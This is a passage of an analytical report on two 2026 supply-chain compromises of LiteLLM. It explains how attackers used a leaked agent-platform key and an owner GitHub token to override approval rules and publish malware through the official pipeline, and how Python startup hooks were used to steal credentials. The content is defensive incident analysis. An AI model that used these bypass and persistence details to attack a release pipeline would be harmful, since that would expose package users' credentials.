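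Veria Labs found a critical flaw in the proxy. LiteLLM says the proxy remembered logged-in users by the first 20 characters of their login tokens. Different tokens often begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge one and take over another user's session. The flaw affected only customers who had turned on an optional login method. Independent researchers reported two other serious flaws, one of which let an attacker log in with a stolen password hash instead of the password. Nothing connects these three flaws to the March attack.

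LiteLLM also began paying for reports of security problems. It offers $1,500 to $3,000 for reporting a way to compromise its supply chain, which is modest compared with what such access is worth to criminals.

### The security certificates

At the time of the attack, LiteLLM advertised two common security credentials, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls, such as how it decides who can use which systems. Type 2 means the auditor checked how those controls worked over a period. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks.

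Two days after the attack, Apostol reported in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM had obtained both certifications through Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for such audits. According to Digital Today, which cites TechCrunch, Delve already faced allegations that it had invented data and used auditors whose checks were only a formality, giving customers a false idea of their own compliance. Delve's founder denied this and offered customers free new audits.

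These allegations do not establish that LiteLLM's own certifications were based on false evidence, or that Delve had any part in the break-in. Even a rigorous audit might not have prevented the break-in. A careful auditor could have asked why a scanning job had access to the publishing token, but neither certification involves inspecting every tool in a pipeline or every package a company releases, so a company can hold both and still install a scanner without pinning its version.

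LiteLLM dropped Delve within a week of the attack. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would seek both credentials again through Delve's competitor Vanta and was looking for independent auditors. TechInformed notes that his announcement did not mention Delve. LiteLLM has since made a new SOC 2 report available to customers, according to its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

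## The second compromise, in October 2026

At about 11:39 UTC on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's rebuilt release pipeline published version 1.107.0, which contained code that stole passwords and keys. The attackers had taken control of the pipeline, so LiteLLM's own systems built, signed and uploaded the malware. In March they had used a stolen token to bypass the pipeline.

### From a leaked key to a release

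Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, and Wang, one of its engineers, published the company's full account two days later. It starts on 27 May, nine weeks after the first attack, with a settings file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained an administrative key for LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system that runs AI agents that write code and propose changes on GitHub. Staff spotted the mistake, deleted the file about three hours later and noted that the key had to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled it.

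Deleting a file from a GitHub project does not remove it from the project's history, which anyone can browse if the project is public. The key stayed there until 22 October, the day after the attack.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attackers used the key to take over the agent platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes. A token limited to a few repositories would have been enough, but LiteLLM had given the platform the login token of the person who owned its whole GitHub organisation. This token came from GitHub's command-line program. Such tokens carry all of their owner's powers, and GitHub does not ask the holder for a second factor, even before sensitive changes. The attackers could now do anything in LiteLLM's repositories that the owner could.

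They used this access to run jobs that copied the secrets available to LiteLLM's build systems, and obtained similar tokens belonging to two engineers. They also got into several other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to AI providers' models.

The release system's instructions were in a private repository and accepted source code only from LiteLLM's own GitHub organisation, BerriAI. The attackers wanted the system to build from a doctored copy in an organisation they had named Berri-AI. The repository's rules required a second person to approve any change to the instructions, and GitHub rejected the attackers' attempt. They then used the owner's token to override the rules and change the instructions. Finally, they started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

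### How LiteLLM's account changed

LiteLLM posted updates throughout 21 October and later warned that some of them were wrong. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the first post, records the early theory that the attackers had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. LiteLLM's final account named the agent platform instead of that server and added the leaked key. On the morning of 23 October, Arghire (2026) correctly reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that hackers had used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve the packages. The article came out about thirteen hours before LiteLLM's final account of where the tokens came from.

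The final account also changed after publication. Jensen and Wang had earlier written that staff overwrote the change containing the key, which suggests that staff had removed it from the public history. According to the revised text, staff only deleted the file, and the original remained visible for almost five months. The revised version is probably the accurate one, because companies rarely invent corrections that make them look more careless.

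Outsiders can check the last steps of the attack better than the first. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the release's source archive with LiteLLM's public code. Singh works for the security company SafeDep and published this comparison on the day of the attack, before LiteLLM had explained the lookalike organisation. Almost everything matched the public code as of 08:50 UTC that day, but the archive's build settings contained an extra line that pulled in a folder of malicious files. No public change in LiteLLM's repository contained the line or the folder. A build from a doctored copy would produce this result, and the match with the 08:50 code means that the attackers finished preparing their copy less than three hours before the release.

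The steps between 10 and 21 October took place in private repositories and internal systems, so the evidence for them is in logs that only LiteLLM and its suppliers can read.

### Why the repairs did not stop it

In its first post, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The final account shows that these controls were not independent. The owner of the GitHub organisation could override or remove the important ones, so anyone with the owner's token could too.

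Trusted Publishing had removed the permanent PyPI token that the attackers stole in March, but PyPI checks only which pipeline requests an upload, not where that pipeline got its source code. In October the request came from the genuine pipeline. Trusted Publishing did make the attack harder, because the attackers had to rewrite the release instructions, which left records on GitHub. But they had owner-level access for eleven days, and LiteLLM discovered the intrusion only after the malware was public.

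Signatures failed for the same reason. They correctly showed that LiteLLM's system had produced the files. In the spring LiteLLM had also planned a signed record of how each release was built from its source. That record might have listed Berri-AI as the origin of the code, but someone would have had to notice the extra hyphen or set a rule to reject unfamiliar names.

The approval step normally required a physical device in LiteLLM's office, so it could have stopped a thief who had only the two engineers' tokens. But earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, and any two engineers could together start and approve a release.

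Jensen and Wang point out that the attackers could have removed the rule themselves with the owner's token. They think the attackers used separate identities to avoid attracting attention in the logs. The relaxed rule therefore made the attack harder to notice, and perhaps quicker, but restoring it would not have been enough. The rule needed to be kept where the GitHub owner's login could not change it.

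LiteLLM had also moved its security scans into isolated environments so that a malicious tool like Trivy could not reach the release secrets. The October attackers did not need such a tool. They found powerful GitHub tokens among the secrets available to build jobs, a weakness similar to the one that exposed the publishing token in March.

Penligent, a security vendor, lists immutable Docker tags among LiteLLM's repairs. An immutable tag always refers to the same image, so an attacker cannot replace version 1.106.2 with a different one. Immutability does not protect against a new version that is malicious from the start, and it does not suit a tag such as `latest`, which is useful only because it moves to new images.

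None of the March repairs addressed the first mistake, which was leaving an exposed secret valid. Aqua Security had made the same mistake before the Trivy attack. LiteLLM replaced all its own exposed secrets after March, but then left a newly leaked key valid in May. The key was still in the public history and still worked when LiteLLM announced its updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, though even a careful audit could have missed the key.

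The GitHub risk was also visible in March, when the attackers defaced LiteLLM's repositories from its chief executive's account. LiteLLM's repairs made it much harder to publish without going through GitHub, so a GitHub owner's login became more valuable to an attacker.

### What version 1.107.0 did

Singh found the same three extra files in all seven wheels, which covered Linux, macOS and Windows. Python loads two of them whenever it starts in the affected environment. One, `cook.pth`, is 12 bytes long and loads the third file, a program that steals secrets. The other, `sitecustomize.py`, starts a backdoor. Python runs any file with that name at startup, a feature meant for administrators who want to adjust its settings.

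Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* also reports that the malware ran even if no program imported LiteLLM. Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes startup hooks, credential theft and remote code loading. LiteLLM's first post described the malware as "compiled", which is misleading for anyone searching an infected machine, because the files Singh lists are Python text, with much of the code compressed and encoded.

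Most of the October program's targets were the same as in March, but it also took passwords saved in web browsers and tokens for AI programming tools. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a more valuable target, the AI provider keys in the LiteLLM proxy's database, which the March malware apparently did not open.

The March attackers used much the same code against several unrelated projects, but at least part of the October program was written for LiteLLM's users. Other criminals had already sought the same data. Penligent cites the security company Sysdig, which saw attackers directly target the parts of LiteLLM's database that hold virtual keys and provider credentials.

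The program encrypted what it found and sent it to `www.litellm.dev`, another imitation of a LiteLLM address. Every hour after that, the backdoor repeated the theft and ran whatever code it downloaded from its server. It found the server's address by reading a file on GitHub. This made it harder to block than the March backdoor, which contacted a fixed domain, because few software companies can block GitHub.

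Because the malware repeated its theft every hour, it could soon steal a new password if an administrator replaced the old one but left the machine infected. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* reports that LiteLLM advised victims to delete the malicious files before using pip to reinstall the clean version 1.106.2, since starting pip first would have run the malware again.

Some detection ideas proposed after the March attack would have failed here. Snyk's suggested search for suspicious terms in .pth files would have missed `cook.pth`, which contained only `import cook`. If PyPI had rejected packages with .pth files, it would have caught this one, but an attacker could have left out that file and relied on `sitecustomize.py` alone. Python's new limits on .pth files do not apply to `sitecustomize.py`.

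### The two attacks side by side

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Malicious copy of Trivy, probably in a CircleCI job | Administrative key in a public repository |
| Secret that let the attackers publish | PyPI publishing token | GitHub organisation owner's token |
| Publishing route | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's official pipeline |
| Trigger | Loading the proxy (1.82.7) or any Python start in the environment (1.82.8) | Any Python start in the environment |
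| Official Docker images | Not affected | Affected under four tags |
| Available on PyPI (UTC) | 10:39 to about 13:11 | About 11:39 to 13:23 |
| Available as a Docker image (UTC) | Never | About 11:46 to 14:20 |
| How people noticed | The malware crashed users' laptops | LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, but its account does not identify who raised the alarm |

The Docker images are the most serious difference, because many companies run the proxy from an official image. In October the pipeline built the images from the same doctored source as the PyPI package, and a container that runs the proxy starts Python as soon as it launches. The company says its private release for enterprise customers was not affected.

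Four tags pointed to the malicious images: `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. An administrator might well have chosen `main-stable` as the cautious option.

Both attacks began while most people in California were asleep. The first upload came at 3:39 a.m. Pacific time, which LiteLLM uses in its reports, in March and at about 4:40 a.m. in October. Detection took roughly 80 minutes each time. In March, PyPI quarantine came 72 minutes after the first report, while in October the PyPI downloads were stopped less than half an hour after LiteLLM learned of the problem. In October, the Docker response took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the staff who had access to the image registry, and the images stayed available for 2 hours 34 minutes.

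The security company Socket published an alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), at 13:41 UTC. By then nobody could install the package from PyPI, but the Docker images were available for another 39 minutes, so anyone who read the alert promptly could still have avoided them.

### Whether pinning or a cooldown would have helped

An exact version pin or a lock file set before 21 October would have kept people who installed from PyPI on an earlier release. EconoTimes' *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026) reports that the security company SlowMist recommended pinning to 1.106.2, and Singh found that version clean.

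A one-day cooldown would also have blocked 1.107.0, because the package was available for only 1 hour 44 minutes.

These user-side defences worked against both attacks because they do not depend on who published the release. A lock file rejects a new file even if its signature is valid. The publisher's repairs confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but in October that did not show the release was safe.

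Docker users needed a separate precaution because cooldowns in pip and uv do not delay container images. Users who had pinned the image to an earlier version were safe, as were those whose servers kept running an image downloaded before the attack. A server set to use `latest` was at risk if it restarted during the window, because Kubernetes by default checks for a newer image whenever it starts a container with that tag. Specifying an image by its digest, a hash of its contents, is the Docker equivalent of using a lock file, because a digest cannot later refer to a different image.

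The October compromise might also have settled the disagreement between William Woodruff and Cal Paterson about whether cooldowns work if everyone uses them. The attack supports Woodruff, who relies on security companies to find malware, if a scanner raised the alarm before 13:00, and Paterson if a user noticed something odd on an infected machine. LiteLLM could clear this up by saying how the compromise was discovered.

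### How many people it reached, and who was behind it

Ten days after the attack, Neely (2026) wrote in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the bad version. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, also cautioned that the figure for the exposure window comes from LiteLLM itself and that SafeDep sells protection against this kind of attack.

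In March, installers downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute. A rough guess for October, based on the same rate over 104 minutes on PyPI, is 81,000 downloads. The true number could be higher if LiteLLM's use had grown, or lower if many users had adopted cooldowns. PyPI's public log should contain the actual number. The query that counts downloads of 1.82.8 would work for 1.107.0 with the version and date changed, though it would not count Docker images.

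The clearest public sign of harm is Martin's report of attempts to use stolen AWS credentials. The attempts had begun by shortly after 16:00 UTC, when LiteLLM had already removed the package and the images. No organisation is known to have publicly identified itself as a victim, whereas Mercor did so about a week after the March attack. Companies that lost only API keys may have replaced them and said nothing, and others may not know they were infected.

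Jensen and Wang do not attribute the attack to a group and write only of "the threat actor". TeamPCP is an obvious suspect because it had attacked LiteLLM before, but there is little public evidence that it was responsible. The .pth file, the imitation domain and the wide search for secrets all resemble the March attack, but security companies had described these in detail months earlier, so anyone could have copied them. TeamPCP had boasted on Telegram and defaced its victims' repositories, while the October attackers seem to have tried to stay unnoticed.

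The attackers' interest in AI provider keys suggests a financial motive, because thieves can use stolen keys to run expensive models at someone else's expense or sell the access. Many criminals share that motive, so it does little to identify these attackers. A technical link, like the shared encryption key that connected the March attacks, would be much stronger evidence of who they were.

### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

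As soon as LiteLLM suspected that GitHub accounts were involved, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident was safe. It locked its public registries and, having learned from the forgotten key, began cancelling all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think the attackers had seen. By 23 October Jensen and Wang were confident enough to plan a new release that day.

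LiteLLM also says that all versions before 1.107.0 are safe. This claim needs checking for releases made after 10 October, because the attackers already had the owner's token by then. Singh independently confirmed that 1.106.2 and two test releases of 1.107.0 were clean, along with the two companion packages that 1.107.0 installs.

On 23 October LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its Docker images. On 15 November, with a test release of version 1.111.0, it switched to keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the system that made it and leaves no permanent key to steal. Keyless signing applies the same idea as Trusted Publishing and has the same limit, because attackers who control the release system can still get a valid signature.

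LiteLLM also made changes beyond the signing key. On 2 November it announced a different release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, which receives fixes for an extended period so that users do not have to keep adopting new features. A slower schedule would ease the pressure that had led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule, and would give cautious companies fewer new releases to trust. On 23 November the company reported that Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, had helped to harden LiteLLM and that fixes were on the way.

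The private registry, which opened on 12 November, is harder to judge. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) promises that LiteLLM will still publish every security fix. Organisations that use the registry gain time to upgrade, but everyone else runs vulnerable software for longer without knowing it.

A private channel can also protect customers from some supply chain attacks while making others harder to detect. LiteLLM's enterprise customers escaped the October malware because they received their software separately. But SafeDep and Socket could examine 1.107.0 within hours because it was public. If attackers published through the private registry, fewer outsiders would be able to spot the malware, and users would have been told to install the release quickly.
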